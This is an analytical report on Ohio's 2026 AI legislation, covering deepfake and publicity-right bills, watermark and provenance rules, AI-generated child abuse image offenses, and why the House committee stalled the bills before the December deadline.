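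The Ohio Senate passed Senate Bill 163 by 30–0 on 20 May 2026, the same day the Senate Judiciary Committee reported it after seven hearings, according to the official summary, *S.B. 163 Bill Analysis* (Fleeson and Keller, 2026). WCPO listed the bill among several stalled AI bills that month, which was true when the article appeared. The Ohio House's *Senate Bill 163* shows that the bill went to Claggett's Technology and Innovation Committee on 27 May. Its sponsors, Republican Sens. Louis Blessing III and Terry Johnson, presented it there on 2 June, and the committee had held no further hearing on it by early December.

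House Bill 185 is in the same committee, but House Bill 786 is in the House Judiciary Committee, according to the Ohio House's *House Bill 786*. Only Senate Bill 163 has passed a chamber. It could become law if the House passed it unchanged and the governor signed it.

Versions of two of these bills also failed in the previous General Assembly. A committee approved *House Bill 367*, which resembled House Bill 185, but the full House never passed it. Blessing and Johnson's earlier bill on watermarks and simulated child pornography, *Senate Bill 217*, did not become law.

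### A property right in one's own image

Ohio already treats the use of a person's image as property, but this mostly protects famous people. Its right-of-publicity law covers a person's name, voice, signature, photograph and likeness, together known as a "persona". Under this law, a football player can charge for appearing in a commercial. The right usually lasts until 60 years after death. Briggs (2025) explains in *H.B. 185 Bill Analysis* that people can sue only if their persona has commercial value and someone used it for a commercial purpose.

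House Bill 185 would remove both conditions. Using anyone's persona without written consent would infringe the right unless an exception applied. The right would also cover a "modified facsimile", meaning a fake that a reasonable judge or jury would confuse with the real person. The fake wouldn't have to involve AI. Adam Mathews, one of the sponsors, said the bill would apply to pictures altered with Photoshop or a glue stick, according to Mahoning Matters' *Ohio deepfake bill built on name image and likeness law*.

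Separate provisions cover deepfake recordings that falsely appear to capture what someone said or did. Such a recording is "malicious" if the person behind it intends the falsehood to harm someone. The provisions would ban making one for distribution, or offering to distribute it, without the written consent of the person shown. The original text would also ban recklessly distributing one.

Even a malicious deepfake would be legal if it carried a conspicuous disclaimer with the name and contact details of whoever was responsible. Parody and fiction would need no disclaimer if the context made clear that the recording was fake, but political ads would always need one. Neither exception would apply to pornography or to recordings of anyone under 17, and the bill gives no reason for setting the cutoff at 17 rather than 18.

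Suppose a landlord in Toledo fakes a recording in which a former tenant seems to admit wrecking her apartment, then sends it to other landlords. She can already sue for defamation, but not under publicity law, because her voice has no commercial value. Under House Bill 185, she could recover her actual losses or choose an award of $2,500 to $10,000, which she could get without proving what each rejected rental application had cost her. The court could also add punitive damages and make the landlord pay to have copies removed. She would have four years to sue.

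If the landlord had first played her the recording and demanded $3,000 to keep it private, he would also have committed extortion, a third-degree felony. The court would have to award her up to $5,000 more, even if no prosecutor had charged him. But the bill lets the court award attorney's fees to whichever side wins, so someone who sued with a weak case would run a serious risk of having to pay the other side's fees. WCPO described the bill's payments as civil penalties, which is misleading because the money would go to the victim, not the state.

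Anyone who bought a deepfake believing it was real could also sue for three times the money lost or a flat $250.

### The film industry's objection

Attorney General Dave Yost, the Ohio Association of Broadcasters and the consumer group Public Citizen all testified for House Bill 185 in June 2025, according to the Ohio House of Representatives. The broadcasters had good reason to support the bill, which would exempt stations that accept payment to air a malicious deepfake. That exemption would not cover a newscast that showed the same clip to debunk it, because the station would not be paid to air it. The station would have to rely on the context to make the falsehood clear.

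The Motion Picture Association opposed the bill that September. It argued that giving everyone a right over noncommercial portrayals would leave filmmakers to prove that an exception covered their work. It cited *Forrest Gump*, which used altered footage to show the hero meeting Presidents Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon. Ohio law has an exception for audiovisual works, but House Bill 185 would deny it to works that contain a convincing facsimile.

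The example shows a defect in the bill. Nobody leaves the film believing that Kennedy met Forrest Gump, so the scene would not be a deepfake under the recording provisions. But the test in the publicity provisions is whether someone would confuse the facsimile with the individual, and the man on screen does look like Kennedy. Using the recording provisions' test for both would protect the film and still help the tenant in Toledo.

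The sponsors' answers made the problem look worse. Ty Mathews told Claggett that a Hollywood filmmaker would need his permission to use his image "in a disparaging way". Adam Mathews added that any other portrayal would need permission too. Ty Mathews then conceded that a public figure might have been a bad example and said the bill protected traditional satire. A law that let politicians veto unflattering films would almost certainly violate the First Amendment.

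The US Supreme Court's one major right-of-publicity case, *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977), came from Ohio. The Court held that a human cannonball could sue a television station for broadcasting his entire act. The broadcast threatened his ability to charge people to watch. House Bill 185 would drop the requirement of commercial value, so the case offers little support for applying the right to ordinary portrayals.

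The association asked the sponsors to restore that requirement, but Adam Mathews said doing so would "gut the bill". The association also wanted the bill to penalize only people who knowingly distribute a deepfake to harass, extort or physically harm someone. That would be too narrow, because it might not cover a landlord who only wanted to ruin a tenant's reputation.

The committee moved partway toward the association's position at the fourth hearing, on 12 May 2026. It accepted an amendment to protect people who share a deepfake believing it is real, according to *Ohio bill to crack down on deepfakes gets some edits* (Ingles, 2026). The amendment also protects internet providers, which Adam Mathews compared to roads. As he described them, neither change would help a filmmaker who knows that a scene is fake. The Ohio House of Representatives lists another amendment for the fifth hearing,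 on 2 June, but does not describe it.

### How AI content gets a label, and loses it

Senate Bill 163 would require generative AI systems to put a visible watermark on every image and video they make. It would also require "covered providers", which make AI systems available to Ohio consumers for personal use, to include provenance data in their systems' output. This data helps people trace where content came from and how it has changed. The definition of covered providers excludes business-to-business use.

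The simplest kind of label is a visible watermark, a logo or a few words that the software places over part of a picture after the model generates it. Anyone can crop the label out or paint over it with another AI tool. When OpenAI launched its Sora video app in autumn 2025 with a moving logo on each clip, websites offering to erase the logo appeared within days.

Provenance data is usually stored in the file itself. Under Content Credentials, a standard backed by Adobe, Microsoft and others, the software records how it made the image and adds a digital signature so that other programs can detect tampering. But a screenshot creates a new file without the record, and many websites remove it from uploaded pictures. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with its credentials intact to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any indication that the video was not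 real.

Google's SynthID and similar systems instead make tiny changes across the whole image that people can't see but a detector can pick up. These watermarks usually survive cropping and compression, but they are less reliable against someone determined to remove them. In 2025 Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo published UnMarker, a program that attacks such watermarks without access to the detector. After the attack, the most resilient watermark tested was detected in only 43% of images.

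Senate Bill 163 defines a watermark as a visible signal, so an invisible one would not meet the bill's watermark requirement. An invisible mark might count as provenance data, although it would normally show only where an image came from, not later edits. A provider would probably have to use a visible label and a signed record, and could add an invisible mark as a backup.

The provenance requirement would also be hard to follow for text. It applies to "any content" from a provider's system, and the bill's definition of generative AI includes systems that write text. When a student copies a paragraph from ChatGPT into an essay, there is no attached file to hold a provenance record. The requirement would be much easier to follow if it were limited to images, video and audio.

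The bill would make it illegal to knowingly remove a required watermark with intent to deceive someone and conceal that AI made the content. It would also ban knowingly distributing fully AI-generated content with false information about its authenticity in order to deceive. The word "fully" excludes real photographs altered with AI, which may be the most convincing fakes.

Labels will help most with honest or careless users. Someone running an open model on a home computer can turn off the watermark before making a picture, so there is no watermark to remove. If people come to expect labels, they may also trust an unlabeled fake more than they do now. These are reasons not to rely on labels as the main protection, but labels that are easy to add can still be useful.

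### The argument over private lawsuits

In the Senate, the question of who could enforce the watermark requirements caused more trouble than the requirements themselves. At a March 2026 hearing, Kevin Shimp of the Ohio Chamber of Commerce and Tony Long of the Ohio Alliance for Civil Justice, a business-backed group, opposed letting individuals sue. Both wanted the attorney general to bring the cases, Mahoning Matters reported in *The question of who has standing to sue*.

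Long imagined a rival hiring someone to hack his tire shop's website and remove the watermarks from its AI-generated pictures, then suing him. The lawsuit would probably fail under the version the Senate passed, because the shop would not have knowingly removed anything or meant to deceive anyone, but defending against it would still cost money.

Blessing replied that an attorney general has to run for election and can accept donations from big technology companies. Then, he said, "all they have to do when they're in office is literally nothing."

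The Senate's version addresses both concerns. A person harmed by a violation must first complain to the attorney general, and can sue for damages only if the attorney general has not sued within six months. That seems fair, because it gives the state a chance to take the case without letting it block the person's claim by doing nothing.

The penalties are less balanced. The attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for removing a watermark, but only a court order against a provider that never added one. A large company could therefore ignore the requirement until a court ordered it to comply, unless someone could prove the missing label had caused them a loss.

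### Voice fraud and fake nudes

Senate Bill 163 would also extend the crime of identity fraud to "replicas", meaning fabricated or altered versions of someone's voice or appearance that seem authentic. Blessing has called identity fraud a major problem because callers can use AI to imitate a relative's voice to take money from older people, Jo Ingles of the Statehouse News Bureau reported.

If a caller used a replica of a man's voice to ask his grandmother for bail money, Ohio could already charge the caller with theft or attempted theft. The bill would add a charge for using the replica to induce a financial decision, even if she sent nothing. The grandson could also sue if the caller were found, but the new charge wouldn't help much with callers overseas.

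Creating or sharing a nude or sexual replica of an adult without consent would also become identity fraud, and the victim could sue. The bill exempts the developer of the technology used unless the developer itself commits the violation. The developer of a standalone image program would probably be exempt. It is less clear whether the exemption would cover a company whose chatbot makes the image and posts it on a social network at a user's request.

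Officials in California and Arizona have opened investigations into sexual images made with Grok, the AI tool on the social network X, according to WCPO's *Ohio lawmakers want to crack down on AI deepfakes*. In his March 2026 State of the State address, Gov. DeWine asked for clear legal tools to hold technology companies "criminally and civilly accountable". The exemption in Senate Bill 163 would make it harder to hold them accountable for sexual deepfakes of adults. Legislators should at least specify when a chatbot's output counts as the company's own act.

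### Two bills against AI-generated child abuse images

DeWine also asked legislators to ban possessing, creating or distributing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, as reported in *Ohio lawmakers grappling with how to regulate AI* (MSN, 2026). Senate Bill 163 and House Bill 786 would both do this by expanding three existing offenses. WCPO reported in May that Senate Bill 163 would make the crime a third-degree felony, while House Bill 786 could make it a second-degree felony, with up to eight years in prison and a $15,000 fine.

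That difference was gone by the time the Senate voted. Fleeson and Keller's summary of the passed version lists the same penalties as the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 786* where the bills overlap. The bills now differ mainly in whether an image has to depict an actual child.

| AI-generated image | Senate Bill 163, as passed by the Senate | House Bill 786, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable real child in sexual activity | Second-degree felony to make or share; fourth-degree to possess | Same |
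| Identifiable real child in a state of nudity | Second-degree felony to make or share; fifth-degree to possess or view | Same |
| Obscene, realistic image of a child who may not exist | Second-degree felony to make or share; fourth-degree to possess | Not covered |

The possession penalties apply to a first offense and rise by one degree for a repeat offender. Both bills keep exceptions for proper medical, scientific and judicial purposes, among others.

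House Bill 786 would require prosecutors to show that an image depicted an actual, identifiable person. They could do so when someone has put a classmate's face on a nude body, but not when the images are realistic but show no identifiable person, and AI can produce those in any quantity. Senate Bill 163 would let prosecutors charge someone over an obscene image that a reasonable person would believe showed a real child, whether or not the child existed.

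The broader ban carries more constitutional risk. Fleeson and Keller warn that a court might compare the new offenses with a federal law that the US Supreme Court struck down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). That law banned images that appeared to show minors, even if they were not obscene and were made without using a real child. Senate Bill 163's offense involving depictions of children who may not exist covers only obscene material, which the First Amendment does not protect, so the ban on making and sharing it has a good chance of surviving.

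A ban on possessing AI-generated child abuse images is harder to defend in court. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state can't punish someone merely for having obscene material at home. It made an exception for child pornography in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), partly because making it harms real children. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on *Stanley* to dismiss a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images of children, and prosecutors appealed.

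The legal case for banning sexual images of identifiable children is stronger. In *Doe v. Boland* (2012), the federal appeals court that covers Ohio upheld damages against an Ohio lawyer who had turned ordinary pictures of two real girls into sexual images. The court reasoned that such images harm the children shown even though no abuse took place. Legislators worried about a challenge could pass House Bill 786's narrower definition and keep the broader ban in separate sections, so that a ruling against one would not endanger the other.

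### What federal law already covers

Federal law already makes AI-generated child sexual abuse material illegal in Ohio. Older federal statutes cover computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from pictures of real children, altered pictures of identifiable children, and obscene depictions of children generally. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, covers both adults and minors, according to Recording Law's *Ohio deepfake laws*.

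The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone without consent, including a realistic AI fake. The maximum sentence is two years in prison when the victim is an adult and three when the victim is a minor. Since May 2026, social platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. This may matter more to most victims than a prosecution, because the image can be removed without identifying who made it.

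WCPO reported that a Columbus man was convicted in April 2026 of creating AI-generated abuse material. This was probably the first conviction under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, since Recording Law gives what appears to be the same prosecution as an example of the act's enforcement. WCPO also reported, citing the Justice Department, that he was the first person in the country convicted of creating such material, but that claim is too broad. In 2023 a federal jury in North Carolina convicted a child psychiatrist who had used AI to turn ordinary photographs of girls into sexual images.

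The federal conviction shows that people in Ohio can already go to prison for this conduct, but county prosecutors can't bring federal charges. They must persuade a US attorney to take the case or find an existing state offense that fits. Ohio is one of five states without a law criminalizing AI-CSAM, according to the child advocacy group Enough Abuse, which WCPO cited.

When a 15-year-old makes fake nudes of classmates, a county juvenile court is usually the best place to handle the case, and federal prosecutors rarely charge minors. But the juvenile court needs a state offense to apply. There is also a gap for images of adults, because the TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes publishing or threatening to publish a fake nude of an adult, but not making and keeping one. Senate Bill 163 would fill both gaps, and federal policy against state AI laws makes an exception for child safety.

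### Sherrod Brown, Jim Hoops and the limits on political deepfakes

AI-generated material in Ohio's 2026 campaigns offered test cases for the bills' rules on political speech. The conservative group Ohio Flyer PAC posted an AI-generated video of Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate for US Senate, refusing to leave a birthday party. Craig Reidel, who won the Republican nomination for a state Senate seat, sent out a mailer during the primary with an AI-generated photo of his opponent, state Rep. Jim Hoops, with drag queens. A separate animation showed Hoops dunking a basketball on a teenage girl. WCPO found no AI disclaimer on any of the three.

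House Bill 185 might not have applied to any of the three. Its recording provisions cover only media that falsely appear to be an authentic record. Most people would see the Brown video as a joke about a politician who won't retire, and the basketball animation as a cartoonish attack. If viewers could mistake either for real footage, the maker would need a disclaimer, because the bill's parody exception excludes political ads.

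The photo with drag queens is much more deceptive because it shows something that could easily have happened. But the bill's definition of a deepfake covers electronic media, video and sound, and Reidel's photo was on paper. Hoops could argue that someone must have made an electronic file first. He would have a stronger case if the definition included printed images.

The bill's publicity provisions would not help much either, because Ohio's publicity law exempts political campaigns that comply with the state's election laws, and Briggs lists no change to that exemption.

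Senate Bill 163 fits the mailer better. Under the bill, creating or using a replica with intent to damage someone's reputation would be identity fraud, and a fake photo meant to turn primary voters against Hoops seems to qualify. The bill could also cover the Brown video, because the man at the party looks like Brown even though the scene is invented. Fleeson and Keller mention no exception for satire or political speech, so a comedian who used AI to mock the governor could be charged with identity fraud, which in Ohio is ordinarily at least a fifth-degree felony.

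The watermark rules would add little. Under them, the attorney general could have sought up to $10,000 if Reidel's campaign had cropped out a required label to fool voters, but failing to mention that an image is AI-generated doesn't clearly count as giving "false information" about it.

A criminal case over the mailer would probably fail in court anyway. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected a crude parody that nobody could reasonably take as fact. Deliberate lies about candidates have some protection too. In 2016 the federal appeals court that covers Ohio struck down the state's ban on knowingly false campaign statements, partly because the ban let officials judge political truth during an election. Senate Bill 163's reputation clause would raise the same problem and doesn't clearly require anyone to be deceived about a fact.

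Hoops could sue for defamation under current law, but he would have to prove that Reidel's campaign knew the photo conveyed something false or recklessly ignored the risk. The campaign presumably knew the photo was fake, so that might be easier to prove than usual. But a verdict would come long after the primary, and courts very rarely stop a political ad before voters see it.

A disclosure rule would be more useful. A bipartisan bill introduced in 2024 would have required disclaimers on AI content about elections, but it did not become law. Such a rule would let Reidel send the mailer if it disclosed that the photo was artificial. It would need to exempt obvious satire, and it should cover paid advertising rather than private citizens' posts. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court held that Ohio could not punish a woman for handing out anonymous leaflets about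 a school tax. House Bill 185's requirement to include a name and contact details could raise the same constitutional problem if a court applied it to individuals.

Federal law already restricts one kind of political deepfake, even without a new Ohio law. According to Recording Law, the Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that robocalls with AI-generated voices are illegal without the recipient's prior consent. Ohio Flyer PAC would have broken federal law if it had used a fake Brown voice in automated calls to voters who had not agreed to receive them.

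## Why the bills did not leave committee

House Bill 524, the chatbot bill, had sponsors from both parties and no opposing witnesses, and the governor had asked for something similar. It still spent more than a year in Claggett's committee without a vote, which the House's rules make easy.

### What the chairman and the Speaker control

Claggett writes the agenda for each of his committee's meetings. Under the Ohio House's *Rules of the House of Representatives of the 136th General Assembly*, he must publish it at least 24 hours ahead, and the committee normally can't consider a bill that isn't on it. He is required to hold only one public hearing on a House bill, and only if a member introduced it by 15 May 2026. Nobody seems to enforce this requirement. House Bill 813, on watermarks and disclosure, was introduced a month before the deadline, but LegiList's record of it shows no hearing.

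Committee members can vote to take up a bill that the chairman left off the agenda, and a majority of the full committee can send a bill to the House. But Republicans hold most of the seats, and a Republican who tried this would be defying both Claggett and the Speaker who appointed him.

Under *H. R. No. 25*, which amended the Ohio House's rules, Speaker Matt Huffman, a Republican from Lima, picks every committee's chairman and members, including the Democrats. The minority leader can only recommend names. Huffman can also abolish a standing committee by sending the House a message.

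Huffman has nearly as much control over the floor. The Rules and Reference Committee, whose members he also appoints, lists the bills for each session. He sets the days when the House takes recorded votes, and he can cancel a session by written notice. So Claggett can stall a bill, but probably not for long if Huffman badly wants it to pass.

Claggett's preferences can't be the whole explanation in any case, since House Bills 525 and 786 stalled in committees that he doesn't chair.

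### Can members force a vote?

House rules let members remove a bill from a committee through a discharge motion, starting 30 days after the House refers the bill. For House Bill 524, that date was 21 November 2025. A majority of the elected members, 50 of 99, must sign the motion in front of the House clerk or an assistant. The clerk then prints their names in the House Journal. The rules allow only one such motion per bill.

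Democrats won 34 seats in 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *2026 Ohio legislative session*, so the motion would need at least 16 Republican signatures. The Ohio House of Representatives lists 18 cosponsors for House Bill 524, including three Republicans: Marilyn John, Jodi Salvo and Heidi Workman. If those three, Ty Mathews and every Democrat signed, the motion would still be 12 signatures short.

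Signing is also a much bigger step than cosponsoring. Donaldson (2026) reported on 17 November, in *Ohio House GOP re-elects Huffman speaker*, that House Republicans had just backed Huffman for another term as Speaker, though the full House makes the final choice in January. Some members of his caucus had voiced frustrations, but a Republican who wants a good committee post in 2027 has good reason not to embarrass him over a chatbot bill.

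Even if the motion has 50 signatures, the House must wait one legislative day before voting on it. If the motion passes, the bill goes on the calendar for the second legislative day after that. If a motion were filed on Tuesday 8 December, the House could therefore vote on the bill on Friday 11 December at the earliest, and only if it met every day.

A floor amendment needs no signatures. When the House takes up another bill on the same subject, any member can offer House Bill 524's text as an amendment by giving it to the clerk an hour before the session. But the majority can table the amendment without debate, and nobody can offer it on the floor again for 90 days without a two-thirds vote. Offering the amendment would put members on the record, but a failed attempt would rule out another for the rest of the year.

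### The reasons legislators gave

Claggett said in November 2026 that none of the eight bills was ready for a vote before the mid-December deadline, Ford reported. He has a point about the drafting, because important wording in House Bill 524 and his own House Bill 469 is still unclear.

But a bill usually becomes ready through committee work, and this committee did little visible work on House Bill 524. The Ohio House lists no amendments at the first four hearings. The sponsors had told Rep. Ron Ferguson that they were open to suggestions, and Gov. DeWine made one in March 2026. According to an article on the Ohio House website, he asked legislators to hold companies accountable for AI that would "encourage, assist, endorse or instruct" people to harm themselves or others. Adding "assist" to the bill would have helped address the suicide notes.

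The committee amended other AI bills. It changed House Bill 185 in May after the film industry objected, and it listed an amendment to the Ohio Right to Compute Act for its meeting on 3 February. House Bill 524 was "not ready", but that doesn't explain why it was still not ready after a year. The sponsors share some responsibility because they could have drafted a substitute themselves.

Most of the other explanations date from May 2026, when WCPO published the four legislative leaders' answers about why the AI bills had stalled. Huffman said technology can be confusing and that it was difficult for members "to wrap our heads exactly around" what they could do. That is a fair reason to be careful with Senate Bill 163's labeling rules, which would be hard to apply to text, but a much weaker reason to delay House Bill 786, which mainly adds AI-generated images to existing crimes.

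Huffman's other concern was legal. He said a state AI regulation is "not just going to be within the state of Ohio" and noted that the federal government typically relies on the Commerce Clause to stop state laws that affect businesses. That clause of the US Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have long read it to limit state laws even where Congress has not acted. A state generally can't favor its own companies over out-of-state ones, or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefit justifies.

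Huffman's Commerce Clause argument is weaker than he made it sound. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court upheld a California law that set housing standards for pigs whose meat is sold in the state, even though most of the farmers affected were elsewhere. The Court rejected the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it changes how companies operate in other states. House Bill 524 would treat Ohio and California chatbot companies alike, so it would probably survive a Commerce Clause challenge. The bill's free-speech problems are more serious, and Huffman didn't mention them.

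"I don't have a specific answer on AI," he told WCPO. "But we're going to work on it."

Senate President Rob McColley, also a Republican, said in the same report that he wanted to make AI-generated pornographic material illegal, like other obscene material and child pornography. He said the delay was because the committee process had to finish, and he hoped for a result "before the end of the year". The Senate finished that process for Senate Bill 163 in May, but the bill then stalled in Claggett's committee.

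Senate Minority Leader Nickie Antonio, a Democrat, said legislators had "to do our homework" and should avoid "knee-jerk responses", although she thought it important to get ahead of dangers to children. She did not blame Republicans. House Minority Leader Dani Isaacsohn also wanted responsible regulation but was more impatient. He preferred federal rules, but said nobody expected the federal government to do anything useful and that Ohio should act. He accused the White House and congressional Republicans of being "bought and paid for by the tech billionaires". His argument supports passing a state law but does not explain why the Ohio House had not passed one.

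Sen. Louis Blessing III, a Republican, has also pointed to the industry's influence. In March 2026, he warned about technology companies' donations to attorneys general. His warning was not about the stalled bills, but the same companies can also give money to legislators.

The hearing records only partly support his concern. Trade groups opposed House Bills 469 and 185, but the records list no opponents of House Bill 524. But a company can influence a bill without testifying against it. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies were trying to shape state safety rules to exempt some of their key products. That could have happened in Columbus too, but the public record on House Bill 524 contains no objections from companies, so industry pressure remains a suspicion.

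### House Bill 84 and the data center rules

House Bill 84, on age checks for pornography websites, was before the same committee and passed the House in March 2026, also after a long wait. The Ohio Senate's *House Bill 84 Committee Activity* lists two hearings in March 2025 and a third almost eleven months later, on 3 February 2026. The committee held its second hearing on House Bill 524 the same day.

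After that, Claggett finished work on House Bill 84 in about four weeks, though the bill had been idle for most of a year. It had a fourth hearing on 24 February and a fifth on 3 March, when a substitute version was under consideration, according to the page for the Ohio House's *Technology and Innovation Committee Meeting* (2026). The House Journal recorded the committee's favorable recommendation on 4 March, and the Ohio House (2026) calendar listed the bill for a floor vote on 18 March.

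The House went ahead with House Bill 84 even though Huffman's objections to AI regulation also apply to it. Many pornography sites operate from outside Ohio, and checking a visitor's age online without collecting sensitive data is technically hard.

House Bill 84 had some advantages over House Bill 524. The 2025 state budget had already required age checks, so the bill mainly had to clarify the attorney general's power to enforce them. The US Supreme Court had also removed much of the legal doubt about such checks when it upheld a similar Texas law in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (June 2025). No court has upheld a law like House Bill 524.

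The bill also had well-placed supporters. Its primary sponsors, Steve Demetriou and Josh Williams, are both Republicans. Attorney General Dave Yost testified for it in person, as did the Center for Christian Virtue, a conservative group with influence at the Statehouse. Claggett cosponsored it. He did not cosponsor House Bill 524, and Yost is not on that bill's witness list, even though his office would have to enforce it. Claggett's support as chairman probably mattered more than the absence of opponents.

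The data center rules also had powerful support but failed. Claggett's committee first heard House Bill 646 on 17 February 2026, according to the Ohio Senate's *House Bill 646 Committee Activity*. In June, lawmakers used the bill to introduce a new set of rules. GovTech's *Ohio Lawmakers Set to Vote on State’s First Data Center Rules* (2026) reported that the bill would halve a sales tax break for future data centers, set standards for their water use and make them pay to connect to utilities.

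Legislators hoped to pass the data center rules in both chambers before their summer recess, possibly less than 48 hours after introducing them (Donaldson, 2026, *Ohio legislators introduce, could advance data center bill in 48 hours*). The effort died late on 10 June because of a debate over a tax break, according to Donaldson's next report, *Tax break debate stalls new Ohio data center laws. What now?* (2026).

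Legislators can write and schedule complicated technology rules within days, but a dispute about money can still keep those rules from passing. The AI bills faced no comparable dispute, since the legislature's budget staff expected most of them to cost the state little. They also lacked the pressure for action that data centers drew. Data centers had a joint House and Senate committee, which on 8 June scheduled testimony from local governments, farmers, contractors and building trades unions, according to the Ohio House's *Committee Schedule* (2026). Data centers were also much more visible to neighbors in legislators' districts than a teenager's conversation with a chatbot. WYSU (2026) published a photograph of signs against a data center lining the streets of Ashville, a village south of Columbus.

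### What the legislature passed instead

After the election, Huffman turned to the balance of power between the legislature and the executive branch. By 10 November, he was considering changes to executive offices before Democrats took over (Trau, 2026, *Ohio Republican speaker considering reforms to executive offices before Democrats take over*).

*How an eight-page Ohio budget bill became a 120-page grab bag* (Tobias and Zuckerman, 2026) reports that Republicans had passed a flurry of bills by 3 December. Some limited Democratic power. Another, the Charlie Kirk American Heritage Act, would permit teachers in schools and colleges to teach the positive influence of "Judeo-Christian" values. It went to DeWine on 2 December (Donaldson, 2026, *Ohio bill weaving Christian teachings into schools off to Gov. DeWine*).

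The change of governor made the abortion bills urgent for Republicans, but not House Bill 524. Most of its cosponsors are Democrats. The next governor would probably be at least as willing as DeWine to sign it, so Republicans who liked the bill could wait until 2027.

Some features of the AI bills may also have become less attractive to Republicans after the election, because legislators who were limiting executive power had little reason to add to it. These features included the commission in House Bill 663 and the new duties that House Bills 524 and 628 would give the attorney general, an elected executive official.

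Limited time and attention probably explain more of the delay than party strategy does. The AI bills had stalled months before anyone knew who would win in November. Party strategy is also a poor explanation for the delay of House Bill 392, the Ohio Right to Compute Act. That bill would restrict state agencies that a Democrat would soon run, so Republicans should have wanted to finish it before January. Yet it apparently made no progress after leaving Claggett's committee in June.

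### House Bill 524's calendar

House Bill 524 had its fourth hearing on 24 March 2026 and its fifth on 9 November. The summer recess and the election campaign account for most of that gap, but the committee also met in the spring without hearing the bill. The Ohio House's *Announcement of Committee Meeting* (2026) lists foreign-made drones, digital assets and the right to repair electronics on the agenda for 19 May. The committee also considered House Bill 185, Senate Bill 163 and House Bill 392 in May and June.

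An earlier gap between meetings apparently lasted almost twelve weeks, from 13 November 2025 to 3 February 2026. The Ohio House's page for the February *Technology and Innovation Committee Meeting* (2026) lists the November minutes for approval, and committees approve minutes at their next meeting.

The fifth hearing took place the same day Trau reported that Ohio probably wouldn't pass AI regulations in 2026. The Ohio House of Representatives' page lists no witness for that hearing. It also lists a sixth hearing for Tuesday 8 December, with no witness, amendment or planned vote shown as of 5 December.

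A planned vote would normally appear on the agenda. When Claggett's committee expected to vote on a manufacturing grant program in October 2025, the Ohio House's *Announcement of Committee Meeting* (2025) marked that bill "Poss. Vote". The House's weekly committee schedule uses similar codes for possible votes, amendments and substitutes. The schedule can change late, and the one for the week of 8 June reached its eleventh revision. The rules also require the notice to name each bill but not to announce a vote, so a bill without a mark could still get one.

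Anyone who wants to fix the wording must give a substantive amendment or substitute to Claggett and the whole committee before midnight on 7 December. He can refuse or postpone anything submitted later, unless two-thirds of the members present overrule him.

The table shows the earliest possible dates for the bill's passage if the committee reports it on 8 December and the Senate does not waive its requirement to consider a bill on three different days.

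| Step | Earliest date | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| House committee report | Tuesday 8 December | Claggett's cooperation and a majority of the committee |
| House vote | Wednesday 9 December | A place on the calendar and 50 votes |
| Introduction and referral in the Senate | 9 and 10 December | Two separate days |
| Senate committee report | Thursday 10 December | A hearing and a majority of that committee |
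| Senate vote | Friday 11 December | A Friday session and 17 votes |
| House vote on any Senate changes | Friday 11 December or later | 50 votes |

If the Senate doesn't meet that Friday, its vote would move to the following week. Republican senators could instead waive the three-day requirement on their own, since that takes 22 votes. Huffman can add or cancel House voting days, so the number left could change. If legislators finish on Wednesday 16 December, they will have seven weekdays from the hearing onward, and neither chamber is likely to vote on all seven.

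The schedule is therefore tight but not impossible. Huffman, McColley and two committee chairmen would all have to make the bill a priority within about a week, and in November Claggett said it wasn't ready. The hearing may still help the sponsors, who could use any testimony or proposed wording when they introduce a new bill in 2027.

### A shortcut through another bill

Legislators could save time by adding House Bill 524's text to a bill that has gone further, as often happens at the end of a term. Axios' *Ohio bills we're watching during the lame duck season* (2024) said the deadline spurs late-night legislating and deals between the two chambers. Bills can gain a lot of text as they advance, as the budget bill did when it grew from eight pages to 120.

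Senate Bill 163 is the most natural bill to add the chatbot penalties to, because it deals with AI, has already passed the Senate, and is in Claggett's committee. If the committee added the penalties and reported the bill, the House could pass it and send it back to the Senate for a single vote on the changes. That would avoid a Senate committee and the three-day requirement.

House rules require a chairman to reject an amendment on a different subject, but they don't prevent a committee from accepting a substitute bill. Ohio's constitution also limits each bill to one subject, though courts usually intervene only when parts of a bill have no plausible connection. Both of these measures regulate what AI systems produce, so a combined bill would probably survive a court challenge.

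The bigger problem is that adding House Bill 524 to Senate Bill 163 could endanger the Senate bill's ban on AI-generated child abuse images. The change would require another Senate vote and would attach a measure with serious free-speech problems to one that no senator opposed. Legislators who care most about the ban would be right to keep the bills separate unless someone first fixes the chatbot language.

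House Bill 392 would be a worse bill to add the proposal to. Combining the two would probably avoid only the committee vote, and House Bill 392's sponsors would probably object to adding a new penalty for AI companies.

The Senate could also bypass Claggett by adding the chatbot text to a House bill already before it. The House would then only need to vote on the change, with no new hearing in his committee. McColley would have to support this, and the AI measure he publicly backed in May was a ban on pornographic material, not a penalty for what chatbots tell their users.

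## Federal pressure and the record of other states

Congress might write national rules, which gave Claggett another reason to wait. Before the legislature's April 2026 break, he wanted his committee to review a new White House plan for federal AI legislation. He said in State Affairs' *White House AI framework draws lawmakers' attention* (2026) that how fast Congress acted "has a bearing on how we act". The plan followed an executive order that President Trump signed on 11 December 2025 to discourage states from regulating AI.

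### How the executive order works

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), instructs federal officials and places no duty on Ohio or any company. Its stated goal is a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Until Congress passes one, federal officials are supposed to act against the state laws they consider most excessive.

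Section 3 gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations, or is unlawful for some other reason. The Justice Department established the task force in a memo of 9 January 2026, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. The task force can't do much about a bill still in committee, because there is no law to challenge.

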